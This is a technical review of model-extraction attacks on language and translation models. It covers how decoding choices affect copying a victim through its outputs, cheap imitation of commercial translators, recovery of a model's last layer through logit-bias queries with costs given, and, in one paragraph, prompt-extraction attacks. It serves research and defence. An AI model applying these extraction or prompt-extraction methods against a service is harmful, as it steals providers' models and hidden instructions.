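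An empty output can be the mode, the model's most likely output, because it needs only one token, the end token. A 25-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 0.4%. If the model gives a probability of 0.5% to stopping immediately, the empty output is more likely than the translation. Beam search usually drops the empty output early, when partial translations are still short enough to have higher probabilities. In this experiment it never returned an empty translation, and empty modes accounted for nearly all of its misses. When the mode was not empty, beam search found it about 88% of the time.

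Kim and Rush's derivation replaces the teacher's distribution with its mode, then approximates the mode with a beam-search output. The second approximation avoids a problem created by the first, because a student trained on the true modes of Stahlberg and Byrne's model would learn to output nothing for half of its inputs. In a stronger model, 25.8% of the modes were empty, and the figures may be quite different for current language models. An attacker who trains on beam-search outputs copies the model together with its search errors, so the copy also reflects the victim's beam width and any rule about output length.

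In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) raise the broader objection that even a sensible mode (the output MAP decoding looks for) reveals little about the model, because it holds so little of the probability. They drew 1,000 plain samples for each sentence in a set of news articles. For translation between English and German, the beam-search output appeared among the samples for only 44% to 49% of the sentences. An output with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so the beam output was probably less likely than that for over half of the sentences. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had far less training data, the beam output appeared for only 5% to 8% of sentences.

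Beam outputs also tended to be shorter than human translations, and their word statistics differed more from those of human text than the samples' did.

A low probability isn't a serious problem by itself. If a model spreads its probability over thousands of translations that differ by a comma or a synonym, each will be unlikely, but any of them will represent the model fairly well. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that researchers should judge a model by its whole distribution, but gives a different reason. It focuses on what causes bad modes and whether methods that look for the mode can still be useful.

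Beam outputs were also much better translations than typical samples. On the English–German news articles, Eikema and Aziz measured 34.9 for beam search and 20.5 for a single sample on METEOR, another score based on overlap with a reference. An attacker who wants a good translator should therefore prefer beam outputs. Their unrepresentativeness matters if the attacker wants the victim's probabilities, since the model may almost never produce a given beam output by sampling.

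### One output or several

The simplest way to train on several outputs per prompt is to use the whole list of finished candidates from beam search, if the service returns it. The extra candidates help only to a limited extent in recovering more of the distribution, because they tend to be similar, and Kim and Rush's lists of five accounted for under 4% of the probability.

Shao, Wu and Feng (2022), in *One Reference Is Not Enough*, got more varied outputs by training three teachers from different random starting points and taking one beam-search output from each. They argue that a non-autoregressive student trained equally on all three outputs would produce a mixture of them, so they gradually shifted the training towards whichever output the student already assigned the highest probability.

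Another option is to pick a better output from the list than the top candidate. In *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (Setiawan, 2023), the top candidates for German–English translation scored 58.8 BLEU, while the best candidate on each list would have scored 67.5. Identifying the best candidate requires the human translation, so Setiawan trained a reranker that chooses a candidate by combining other models' scores. Its choices scored 60.4 BLEU with 72 models and 60.3 with only five.

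Students trained on parallel text scored 48.8 with the human translations, 49.6 with the top beam outputs and 50.0 with the reranked ones. Students trained on a separate set of German text without translations showed a wider gap, scoring 50.9 with the top outputs and 52.2 with the reranked ones. But the five scoring models included a public translation model with 4.7 billion parameters, so some of this improvement came from models other than the teacher. This is acceptable to an attacker who only wants good translations, but it makes the student a less faithful copy of the teacher.

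#### Minimum-Bayes-risk outputs

Minimum-Bayes-risk (MBR) decoding chooses the output that is most similar, on average, to the model's other outputs. It draws a set $H$ of samples and returns

$$y^{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{r \in H} u(h, r)$$

where $u$ is a similarity score. In the toy model, suppose $u$ is the share of words that match, position by position. Over many samples, the first word is "the" 50% of the time and the second is "red" 66% of the time, so "the red" has an average similarity of (0.50 + 0.66) / 2 = 0.58. The mode, "a red", has (0.40 + 0.66) / 2 = 0.53. MBR decoding therefore returns "the red", although "a red" is almost twice as likely. An empty translation would do badly here because it resembles nothing else in the set.

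Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, trained translation models on outputs chosen this way. Students trained on such outputs from a large language model did better than students trained on human translations. Wang, Briakou and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Throw Away Data*, compared beam outputs with the single best MBR output and with the 40 best, chosen from 256 samples per sentence. Their teachers and students were versions of Google's PaLM 2. The scores below use BLEURT, a neural network that rates a translation against a human reference.

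| Training data | Smallest student, English–German | Larger student, English–German | Smallest student, English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 0.651 | 0.763 | 0.516 |
| Beam search | 0.654 | 0.776 | 0.555 |
| Best MBR output | 0.681 | 0.784 | 0.531 |
| 40 best MBR outputs | 0.702 | 0.787 | 0.570 |

The 40 best outputs beat beam search in all three columns, but the single MBR output lost to it in one. The comparison also has a problem, because Wang and colleagues used BLEURT both as the similarity score $u$ and as the evaluation metric. When they scored the smallest English–German student with BLEU on a different test set, the single MBR output did worse than beam search (16.2 against 19.5), while the 40 best did better (20.9). The case for using many good outputs is therefore fairly strong, but whether to replace one beam output with one MBR output depends on the metric.

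Wang and colleagues also trained students on 5 to 40 random samples per sentence, excluding tokens with a probability below 2% during sampling. These students did about as well as those trained on beam outputs, whereas Zhou and colleagues saw a collapse with plain sampling. The contrast suggests that a capable student can learn from varied data if the decoder excludes the least likely tokens.

An attacker can't use MBR selection on a victim that returns only its top beam output, because there is only one candidate. The method does work against a victim that samples. Wang and colleagues estimate that training on the 40 best outputs needs about one fifteenth as many source sentences as training on beam-search outputs to reach the same quality. But each sentence takes 256 samples, so the attacker would need about 17 times as many outputs in total. This could still be worthwhile if good prompts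 are scarce, or if the attacker wants higher quality than beam outputs can provide.

### Sampling from the copy

An attacker can train a copy on beam outputs and then sample from it. The samples should mostly be good, because the copy's probability is concentrated near outputs that the victim would return. If Kim and Rush's student were sampled without reshaping its distribution, it would produce its own greedy output about 17% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the teacher.

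A student trained on beam-search outputs won't produce samples as varied as the victim's. Wang and colleagues drew five samples per sentence from each of their students and measured how much they overlapped. Students trained on beam outputs had relatively low diversity. Students trained on a single minimum Bayes risk (MBR) output per sentence were the most diverse, and diversity fell as the number of MBR outputs rose. Wang and colleagues have no explanation for this. The results show that a copy trained on one output per prompt can still produce diverse samples, and that how the decoder chooses that output also matters.

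Raising the copy's temperature makes its samples more varied but doesn't restore the victim's probabilities. A copy that perfectly reproduces the toy victim's beam-search behavior gives five of the six outputs zero probability at any temperature. A real copy gives them small probabilities, which a higher temperature increases. But the victim's answer to a prompt doesn't show how likely its other outputs were, so the copy can get their relative probabilities only from other prompts or from what it learned before the attack. These estimates may be roughly right, especially if the copy started as a good language model, but an attacker who sees only beam outputs can't check them against the victim.

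## Extraction of systems that return one fixed output

The researchers in the previous section trained their own teacher models, but the same method also works on systems that belong to someone else. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) showed this for commercial translation. The researchers first copied their own victim models, which decoded greedily, and then copied the Google, Bing and Systran systems.

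### Simulated victims

Wallace and colleagues ran the simulations on German–English translation. They trained a victim on transcripts of TED talks, sent it German sentences, and trained a copy on its greedy translations. A real attacker wouldn't know the victim's architecture or training data, so the researchers varied the architectures and the queries. Each model was either a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, or a convolutional network, an older design. The queries were either the sentences the victim had trained on or three times as much text from the proceedings of the European Parliament.

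| Victim | Copy | Queries | BLEU, TED talks | BLEU, news | Overlap with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | (victim's own score) | – | 34.6 | 19.8 | – |
| Transformer | Transformer | Same | 34.4 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Different | 33.9 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | Same | 34.2 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | Different | 33.8 | 18.9 | 63.2 |
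| Convolutional | (victim's own score) | – | 34.3 | 19.2 | – |
| Convolutional | Transformer | Same | 34.2 | 19.3 | 69.7 |

The last column measures agreement with the victim, as BLEU against its translations. For comparison, two Transformers trained on the same human translations from different random starting points scored 62.1 BLEU against each other.

The attack was almost completely successful at reproducing task performance. The worst copy scored 0.8 points below its victim on TED talks, and the best scored very slightly above its victim on news.

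The agreement results are more mixed. The two independently trained models had an overlap of 62.1 with each other. A copy with the victim's architecture and source sentences had an overlap of 69.7 with the victim, while a copy with a different architecture and different sentences reached only 63.2. This comparison probably understates what the second copy learned, since the two independent models shared the same design and data. But even 69.7 is far from identical output. A copy of a greedy victim can in principle reach a loss of zero, but these copies had far too little data, or perhaps training, to do so.

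A copy trained on the victim's translations also improved faster than the victim had when trained on human translations of the same German sentences. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to model translations being simpler, which fits the measurements by Zhou and colleagues in the previous section. Copies still learned from the victim's translations of parliamentary sentences, though more slowly.

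### Google, Bing and Systran

Wallace and colleagues translated about 4.5 million English sentences into German with each commercial system and trained a large Transformer on the results.

| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, BLEU on news | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Copy, BLEU on news | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Service, BLEU on TED talks | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Copy, BLEU on TED talks | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
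| Overlap of copy and service, news | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |

They also copied Google's Nepali–English system, using roughly 2.1 million Nepali sentences from Wikipedia and the web. Google's system scored 22.1, the copy 22.0, and the best public system 15.1. An attacker gains the most when little public training data exists and the service far outperforms free alternatives.

The attack was cheap. At the prices of the time, translating all the English sentences would have cost $12,803 through Google's paid interface or $6,000 through Bing's. An attacker could instead have scraped a free online demo for around $10, using the cheapest rented computers. At five seconds per sentence, this would have taken about 6,200 hours of machine time. These estimates exclude the cost of training the copy.

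The copies reproduced some of the services' mistakes as well as their translation quality. Wallace and colleagues used the copies to design adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a bad translation. In one example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence made Google's German translation give the temperature as 22 °C. Examples designed on a model trained on public human translations caused errors in Google's system 8.8% of the time, and examples designed on the Google copy did so about twice as often.

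Wallace and colleagues showed that an attacker can copy such translation systems, but not that determinism was the reason the attack worked. They never changed how a victim chose its outputs, except when testing a defence that deliberately returns misleading translations. Nobody outside the three companies knew how the services decoded. The services' BLEU scores make plain sampling unlikely, since single samples from a translation model are usually much worse than beam outputs, but the services could have used greedy decoding, beam search or something else.

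They do remark that some kinds of randomness would only slow an attacker down. But their examples are noise added to a classifier's probabilities and random changes to the model's parameters, and they didn't test either on translation.

### Code skills of larger models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to text-davinci-003, a general-purpose OpenAI model, in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*. Copying everything such a model can do would take a model of similar size, so they tried to copy three programming skills separately. They built their copies from two small public models, CodeT5 with 220 million parameters and CodeBERT with 125 million.

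The table shows the results for CodeT5. The last column is for the same small model trained on the same prompts, but with the public dataset's own answers. The scores for code are CodeBLEU, which averages two measures of word overlap, a comparison of the programs' syntax, and a comparison of how data moves through them. The scores for summaries are ordinary BLEU, because the summaries are in English.

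| Task | Planned queries | Victim | Copy | Trained on public answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code from a description | 2,000 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 11.5 |
| Translate Java into C# | 10,000 | 69.2 | 72.2 | 27.2 |
| Summarise code | 8,000 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.3 |

The victim's answers were far better training data than the public ones on the first two tasks, but hardly better on the third. The copy's win over the victim on summaries is less impressive than it looks, because the reference summaries are very short and the victim often lost points for adding correct detail. A second victim, gpt-3.5-turbo, gave similar results at a tenth of the price per query. All of these scores measure task performance, not agreement between the copy and the victim.

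Li and colleagues also ran a small test of the victim's decoder on the summarising task. They tried 25 combinations of temperature and top-p, with 50 queries for each, and counted how many of the victim's answers were closer than average to the human summary. The best combination was 0.5 for both settings, and extreme values did worse. The test doesn't show which combination is best for extraction, because they scored the victim's own answers and didn't train a new copy for each combination. The counts are also noisy. If about half of the 50 answers pass, chance alone moves the count by three or four, and the highest of 25 such counts will usually overstate how well its combination performs.

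It isn't clear whether they then collected their main training data with temperature and top-p both at 0.5. If they did, the victim was sampling with only a little randomness. With top-p at 0.5, a token with a probability of at least one half is the only one left, so the decoder always picks it. In the toy model, the first token would always be "the", followed by "red" in 57% of runs and "blue" in 43%. A success at this setting would show that copying can work despite a little randomness, but it wouldn't tell us much about a service with a fixed temperature of 1.

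The wording of the prompt seemed to matter more than either setting. For the Java translations, adding a few worked examples to each prompt raised the copy's score from 36.3 to 72.2.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would collect one victim's answers to the same prompts under several decoders, train an ordinary autoregressive copy on each set, and measure how well each copy agrees with the victim. A limited search found no such study. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of four decoders comes close, but it used non-autoregressive students and measured translation quality rather than agreement.

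*Behavioral Skill Reconstruction* (Hua, Xu and Li, 2026) reports a more recent test that varies only the victim's temperature, but the target is a hidden "skill" rather than a model. A skill is a package of instructions, data and code that an AI agent loads for a particular job. It might contain a company's price list or its rules for sorting documents by urgency. The attacker sends ordinary requests, studies the answers, and writes a program that behaves like the skill. The score is the share of new inputs on which the program gives the right answer.

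Hua and colleagues ran this on eight skills with three victim models at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1. They also tried asking each question three times and keeping the most common answer.

| Victim's temperature | One answer per question | Most common of three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 62.0% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 65.0% | 61.7% |

The differences between temperatures are well within the noise. The standard deviations for individual victims ranged from 20 to 41 points, so the test could easily have missed a real drop of several points. The test is still some evidence against a large effect. Taking the most common answer didn't help, as it should have if randomness in the answers were the attacker's main problem.

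This result is expected for a task with short, definite answers. A model that has read a price list probably gives nearly all its probability to the correct price, so its output barely changes between temperatures of 0 and 1. A translation or an essay has thousands of acceptable versions, so temperature affects the output much more. The result therefore should not be generalized to copying a model that writes long texts.

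*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports a similar finding for attacks that trick a service into revealing its hidden prompt. Switching three open models from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 had a negligible to small effect on the attacks, depending on the model. But a hidden prompt is one fixed text, so the attacker only needs the victim to repeat it and doesn't need to learn how the victim would answer other queries.

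A small change to Wallace and colleagues' simulation would fill the gap. Someone could train a second copy on outputs sampled from the same victim and compare the two copies. They would also have to measure how closely the victim's own samples for the same input match each other, because low overlap between copy and victim could otherwise look like a failure to learn.

### Exact comparisons between scores

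The case for determinism is much clearer when an attacker wants to recover the victim's parameters rather than copy its behaviour. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models and the width of three more.

The last layer of a language model turns a list of $h$ internal numbers, the hidden state, into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. If $g(p)$ is the hidden state for a prompt $p$, the scores are

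$$z = W g(p)$$

where $W$ is a table of parameters with one row per token and $h$ columns. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while $h$ is only a few thousand. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same $h$ columns. If $h$ were 2, the attacker could collect two lists from different prompts and then write every later list as a mixture of those two. So by collecting lists until new ones stop adding anything, the attacker learns $h$. The same calculation gives $W$ itself, except for an unknown $h \times h$ table that multiplies it and that no number of queries can remove.

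Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned the full list of scores, but several let users add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's score before the decoder picked a token. If the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token, users can measure the scores with this bias from the output text alone.

In the toy model, "the" has a first-token probability of 0.5 and "a" has 0.4, so their scores differ by log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.223. If the attacker adds 0.20 to the score of "a", the service still returns "the". If they add 0.25, it returns "a". Each answer shows with certainty whether the difference is larger or smaller than the amount added, so the attacker can halve the remaining range with every query. Starting from a range of 0 to 1, ten queries give the difference to within 0.001. Beam search gives the same answers as greedy decoding if the attacker asks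 for only one token.

Under sampling, a single answer reveals very little, because both tokens turn up often whichever has the higher score. The attacker has to estimate the difference from how often each appears. After $n$ samples, the standard error of that estimate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.5\,n} + \frac{1}{0.4\,n}} \approx \frac{2.1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so reaching 0.001 takes about 4.5 million samples. Greedy decoding halves the error with each new query, whereas sampling halves it only when the number of queries quadruples.

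In practice greedy decoding is slightly less exact than this. The search brings two tokens to nearly equal scores, where rounding differences between batches can change which one is returned. This limits the precision, though repeating the last few queries should help.

Carlini and colleagues developed a faster version that changes many tokens' scores at once. It used 3.7 queries per score and recovered each score to about 18 bits of precision without seeing any probabilities. When the service also returned log probabilities for its top five tokens, a simpler method used 0.25 queries per score and reached 23 bits.

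The researchers used the simpler method on OpenAI's models, so those results depended on log probabilities, not a deterministic decoder. For the small models ada and babbage, they found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 and recovered the whole last layer for $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800 in queries. They didn't extract the full layer of either version, which they estimated would cost $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those for gpt-3.5-turbo.

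Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found much the same attack and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096. They also found that OpenAI's service sometimes returned slightly different probabilities for identical queries, perhaps because several machines were running the model. They solved this by leaving two tokens unbiased in every query. The difference between those tokens' log probabilities identifies which version of the model answered, so the attacker can sort the answers by version. With four versions, this raises the estimated number of calls needed for one full list of probabilities from 25,000 to 133,000.

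An attacker who sees only sampled text can't use this method. The attacker can distinguish a few versions of the same probabilities, but a sampled token doesn't show how likely it was to be drawn.

The last layer is a small part of a model and can't generate text alone, so recovering it gives an attacker some information about the victim model but not a working copy. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical use for what they had recovered.

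OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log probabilities it returns, which blocks the method that reads those log probabilities but not the search that uses text alone. A provider could block that search too by removing the logit bias or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. A provider could also force users to sample, which would leave an attacker with millions of noisy comparisons to make instead of ten exact ones. The fixed temperature of 1 that users have reported for some GPT-5 models would have this effect, whatever OpenAI's reason for it.

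## What changes when outputs are sampled

Suppose an attacker sends the toy prompt once to a service that uses plain sampling and gets "one red". Whether this is a good training example depends on what the attacker wants to copy.

If the goal is to copy the victim's best answer, "a red", then 64% of the service's answers to this prompt are wrong labels, including "one red", and most of the training data is noise. If the goal is to copy the final distribution, "one red" is a good example, because the victim returns it 10% of the time and an accurate copy should too.

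### Noise that averages out

Ordinary training on sampled outputs leads towards the final distribution, and the reason is visible in a single training step. Each example pushes up the copy's score for the token that occurred and pushes down its scores for the others. If the copy gives a token a probability of $q$, the log loss pushes the score up by $1-q$ when the token occurs and down by $q$ when it doesn't. If the victim picks the token with a probability of $p$, the average push is

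$$p(1-q) - (1-p)\,q = p - q$$

Suppose the copy starts with "the" 40% of the time and the victim 50%. Half the sampled examples push the copy's score for "the" up by 0.6 and the other half push it down by 0.4, so on average it rises by 0.1. Once the copy reaches 50%, the pushes cancel. Under beam search, every example for this prompt starts with "a", so no example pushes the score for "a" down, and the copy's probability for "a" keeps climbing towards 1.

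With enough data, and a copy able to represent the victim's probabilities, training on samples therefore converges to the final distribution. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, start from the same ideal loss as Kim and Rush and also replace the teacher's distribution with a single output. They note that recent work on reasoning models mostly uses a random sample, whereas Kim and Rush used a beam output. For any one prompt, a single output approximates the distribution very poorly. But the errors from random samples average out over many draws, while the errors from beam outputs stay the same however much data the attacker collects.

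Averaging reduces the error slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws. Attackers will rarely send one prompt thousands of times, so the copy has to combine evidence from many similar prompts.

An attacker who only wants the best answer can use the same data. Once a copy has learned the six probabilities, beam search on the copy with a width of 2 returns "a red" every time, as the service would have if it had used beam search. A copy trained only on "a red" has no evidence about the other five outputs. One sample gives less information about the best answer than one beam output does, but a large set of samples gives more information about the model.

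### Perfect copies that rarely match

The attacker's next problem is telling whether the copy is any good. With a sampled victim, the chance that the victim and the copy print the same output is

$$\sum_y P(y)\,Q(y)$$

In the toy model, the expected exact-match rate is about 23% for a copy that has learned all six probabilities exactly and 36% for one that always prints "a red". Two independent samples from the victim also match only about 23% of the time, so a perfect copy can't be expected to score higher. No copy can have an expected rate above 36%, because the rate is an average of the victim's probabilities and can't exceed the largest of them. A copy therefore maximizes its expected exact-match rate by always printing the victim's most likely output, whatever the victim's probabilities are.

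The table adds a third copy, which has learned the right probabilities but which the attacker samples at a temperature of 0.5.

| Copy | Exact match | Log loss on victim's outputs | Best distinguishing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 22.7% | 1.61 | 0 |
| Same, at temperature 0.5 | 24.4% | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| Always "a red" | 36.0% | infinite | 0.32 |

Of the three measures, only exact match ranks the three copies in the wrong order. The attacker doesn't know the lowest achievable log loss, but it is the same for every copy of a given victim, so the copy with the lower loss is still the closer one.

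The last column comes from a game for testing copies, proposed in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026). A judge sees output from either the victim or the copy, with equal chances, and guesses which model wrote it. The advantage is the judge's accuracy minus one half. Against the copy that always prints "a red", the best strategy is to guess "copy" for "a red" and "victim" for anything else. This strategy is right 82% of the time, so the advantage is 0.32. Against the exact copy, no strategy does better than random guessing.

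Hasan argued that exact equality is the wrong test for language models, then played this game with real ones. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the student, on 4,000 answers from Qwen2.5-3B, the teacher. Another model saw both models' answers to the same prompt and tried to pick out the teacher's. Its advantage was 0.158 before the student was trained and 0.081 afterwards. These figures count only the prompts for which it made the same choice when the two answers swapped places, which after training were just 53% of the test set.

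A low advantage is also less convincing when it comes from a weak judge, which can miss differences that a better one would find. In Hasan's second pair of models, from the Llama family, one trained classifier did no better than chance at telling teacher from student after training, while another was right 54.5% of the time.

Agreement can still be useful for sampled victims if the attacker measures it three ways: between two samples from the victim, between two samples from the copy, and between the victim and the copy. The first two rates added together, minus twice the third, give

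$$\sum_y P(y)^2 + \sum_y Q(y)^2 - 2\sum_y P(y)Q(y) = \sum_y \big(P(y)-Q(y)\big)^2$$

which is zero only for a perfect copy. For the copy that always prints "a red", it is 0.227 + 1 − 0.72, or about 0.51. This needs nothing but text. However, it works only where outputs are short enough to match sometimes. If two independent answers have a 95% chance of continuing with the same token at every step, they are identical after 100 tokens only 0.6% of the time. Longer answers need a graded score such as BLEU.

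Task performance needs no adjustment of this kind, though the attacker should average over several samples if the copy's own outputs vary.

### What truncation removes

Under top-p sampling with $p = 0.8$, the toy service never returns "one red" or "a blue", even though the model gives them a combined probability of 14%.

Repeating the prompt lets an attacker estimate the output frequencies to any precision, but those frequencies don't determine the model's original probabilities. The service starts with "the" in 56% of runs and "a" in 44%, because the decoder removes "one" and rescales the remaining probabilities, 0.5 and 0.4, to sum to 1. A model with first-token probabilities of 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19 would produce the same percentages. After "a", the service always prints "red", and would do so whether "red" had a probability of 0.8 or 0.999.

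Some information remains. Rescaling leaves ratios unchanged, so the ratio between "the" and "a" is still 5 to 4. An attacker who knows that $p$ is 0.8, perhaps by one of the methods in the next section, also knows that the removed tokens had a combined probability of at most 0.2 at each step. Knowing $k$ in top-k sampling gives no such limit, because the $k$ most likely tokens may hold most of the probability or very little of it.

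Unlike truncation, lowering the temperature makes unlikely words rarer without removing them. At a temperature of 0.5, "one" starts 2.4% of outputs instead of 10%, so the attacker needs about four times as much data to see it equally often. But once a copy has learned these altered probabilities, the attacker can recover the original ones by sampling from it at a temperature of 2, which exactly reverses the change.

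This also means an attacker shouldn't give the copy the victim's decoder settings. The copy learns the token probabilities after the decoder has changed them, so using the same settings would change them again. Suppose the victim's model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.78 and 0.05, with smaller values for the rest. Top-p sampling at 0.8 keeps both, and the service outputs the second about 6% of the time. A perfect copy learns probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. If the copy also uses top-p sampling at 0.8, the first token alone passes the threshold, so the second never appears.

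*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) left plain sampling out of its experiments. The teacher models' original training had deliberately raised the probabilities of rare tokens, and plain samples would have been much worse translations. For models like these, truncation hides part of the distribution from the attacker but also gives the attacker cleaner training data.

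### Samples against beam outputs

Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues make most of the comparison missing from the work on commercial translation systems. They trained ordinary student models, which generate one token at a time, on outputs that one teacher produced with several decoding methods. However, they measured translation quality, not the students' agreement with the teacher.

The main teacher was NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the students had 65 million. They were tested on seven pairings of English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara. As expected, the teacher's samples were worse translations than its beam outputs. On chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words, the teacher's Swahili-to-English translations scored 63.5 with beam search, 57.0 with top-p sampling at 0.7, and 52.3 with top-k sampling at $k = 10$.

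With 100,000 source sentences and one translation of each, students generally learned more from beam outputs than from samples. With ten translations of each sentence, the order mostly reversed, and students trained on samples did significantly better than those trained on beam outputs for five of the seven pairs. The first result fits the explanation that sampling adds noise, while the second fits the explanation that samples carry more information about the teacher.

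The ten samples seem to have helped because they varied, not because one of them happened to be good. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues used an automatic quality score to pick the best of the ten top-p samples for each English sentence, then trained a Swahili student on those alone. It did about as well as a student trained on a single random sample for each sentence.

Variety helped partly by introducing more words. Beam search overuses common words, and a student can't learn a word that never appears in its training data. More varied data produced better students, even when the translations were worse, until the training text covered about 87% of the words in the Swahili test set, or 95% for English. Beyond that, translation quality mattered more. This probably explains why samples had no consistent advantage with a million source sentences, since a corpus of that size contains most of the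 useful words whichever decoder is used.

The comparison that used ten translations per sentence from every decoder slightly overstates how useful beam search is to an attacker, because a deterministic service usually returns only its top output. For every language pair except English to Igbo, students trained on ten translations per sentence, from any of the decoders, were significantly better than students trained on one beam output. But if each query returns one translation, getting ten takes ten times as many queries, and an attacker with plenty of source text could use those queries on new sentences instead.

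### Two different temperatures

Papers on distillation use "temperature" for two settings. The generation temperature affects which text the victim model generates, and it is the only one relevant to an attacker who sees only text. The loss temperature is a number that divides both the teacher's and the student's raw scores inside the training loss, which changes the targets the student learns from at each step but not the text.

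With a loss temperature of 2, the toy model's first-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become targets of about 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. The student trains on all three targets at once, and the training text stays the same. With a generation temperature of 2, the victim would instead start 19% of its outputs with "one" and continue from there. In a long answer, each unusual token makes the next one harder to get right.

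The loss temperature can make a large difference. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, trained a small GPT-2 model on a larger one's probabilities. When the loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, tuning the loss temperature raised the student's average score on ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, from 19.7 to 25.5. With the divergence in the opposite direction, the gain was only 0.5. But an attacker can't compute either loss without the victim's probabilities.

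*Let the Data Decide* (2026) gave students the teacher's probabilities for only its top 256 tokens. The loss temperature could shift probability among those tokens but couldn't restore the others. Top-k sampling puts the same limit on text.

### The victim's generation temperature

The theory predicts that a copy trained on samples at some temperature will learn the final distribution at that temperature. *Temperature-Centric Investigation of Speculative Decoding with Knowledge Distillation* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this for a different purpose. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large one checks them, which saves time when the large model accepts them. Under the standard rule, the chance of acceptance is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions, so the speedup indirectly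 measures how well the small model has learned the large one's probabilities.

Ouyang and colleagues generated answers to 51,000 prompts with Llama-2-13B-chat at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, and trained a separate 68-million-parameter student on each set. They kept the loss temperature at 1 throughout. The speedup was usually greatest when the student had learned from text generated at about the temperature both models were running at, and generation was up to 24% slower when the temperatures didn't match. The benefit of matching shrank as the temperature rose, from about 31% to 7%. These results fit the prediction quite well, but they don't show whether the students had acquired any of the teacher's skill.

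*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured skill directly, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers trained a student, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, on answers from 15 teachers at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, with 16 answers per problem. As the temperature rose, the student's accuracy improved and then fell. The best temperature was 0.8 with a three-billion-parameter teacher and 0.4 with a related teacher half that size. A weaker model's less likely answers may contain more mistakes, which would make a low temperature safer, but two teachers aren't enough to establish this.

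Panigrahi and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two effects of temperature on the student's gradients, the changes that each example makes to its parameters. A higher temperature made the gradients more varied, which is useful, but also larger, which suggests that the data are harder for the student to fit. Their score, GRACE, combines the two effects. It predicted best temperatures of 0.9 and 0.5, close to the real values. Computing it requires only the student and a small sample of the teacher's text, so an attacker could use it to choose a temperature before paying for the full set of queries, if the service lets users set it.

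The newest of these experiments used much stronger models. Yan and colleagues sampled mathematical answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained Qwen3-4B on them. They then repeated the test with Qwen3-Next-80B as the teacher. The scores are percentages on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Teacher | Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
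| gpt-oss-120b | 50,000 at temperature 0.6 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50,000 at 1.0 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100,000 at 1.0 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50,000 at 0.6, then 50,000 at 1.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 25,000 at 0.6 | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 25,000 at 1.0 | 82.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 25,000 at 0.6, then 25,000 at 1.0 | 83.1 | 73.1 |

With gpt-oss-120b, the higher temperature produced the better student on both tests. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the data covering more of the answers the teacher can give. They also found that a temperature of 1.0 produced rare and possibly noisy answers that a small student struggles to learn, and that doubling this data helped on only one of the two tests. Training on low-temperature answers first and high-temperature answers second worked best, beating the same total amount of high-temperature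 data by 2.1 and 2.4 points.

The second teacher gave a gain on one test and a small loss on the other. Each year of AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than that. The results are therefore fairly weak evidence that a temperature of 1.0 is better than 0.6, but much stronger evidence that sampling at 1.0 doesn't cause a large drop in scores, since none of the four comparisons shows one.

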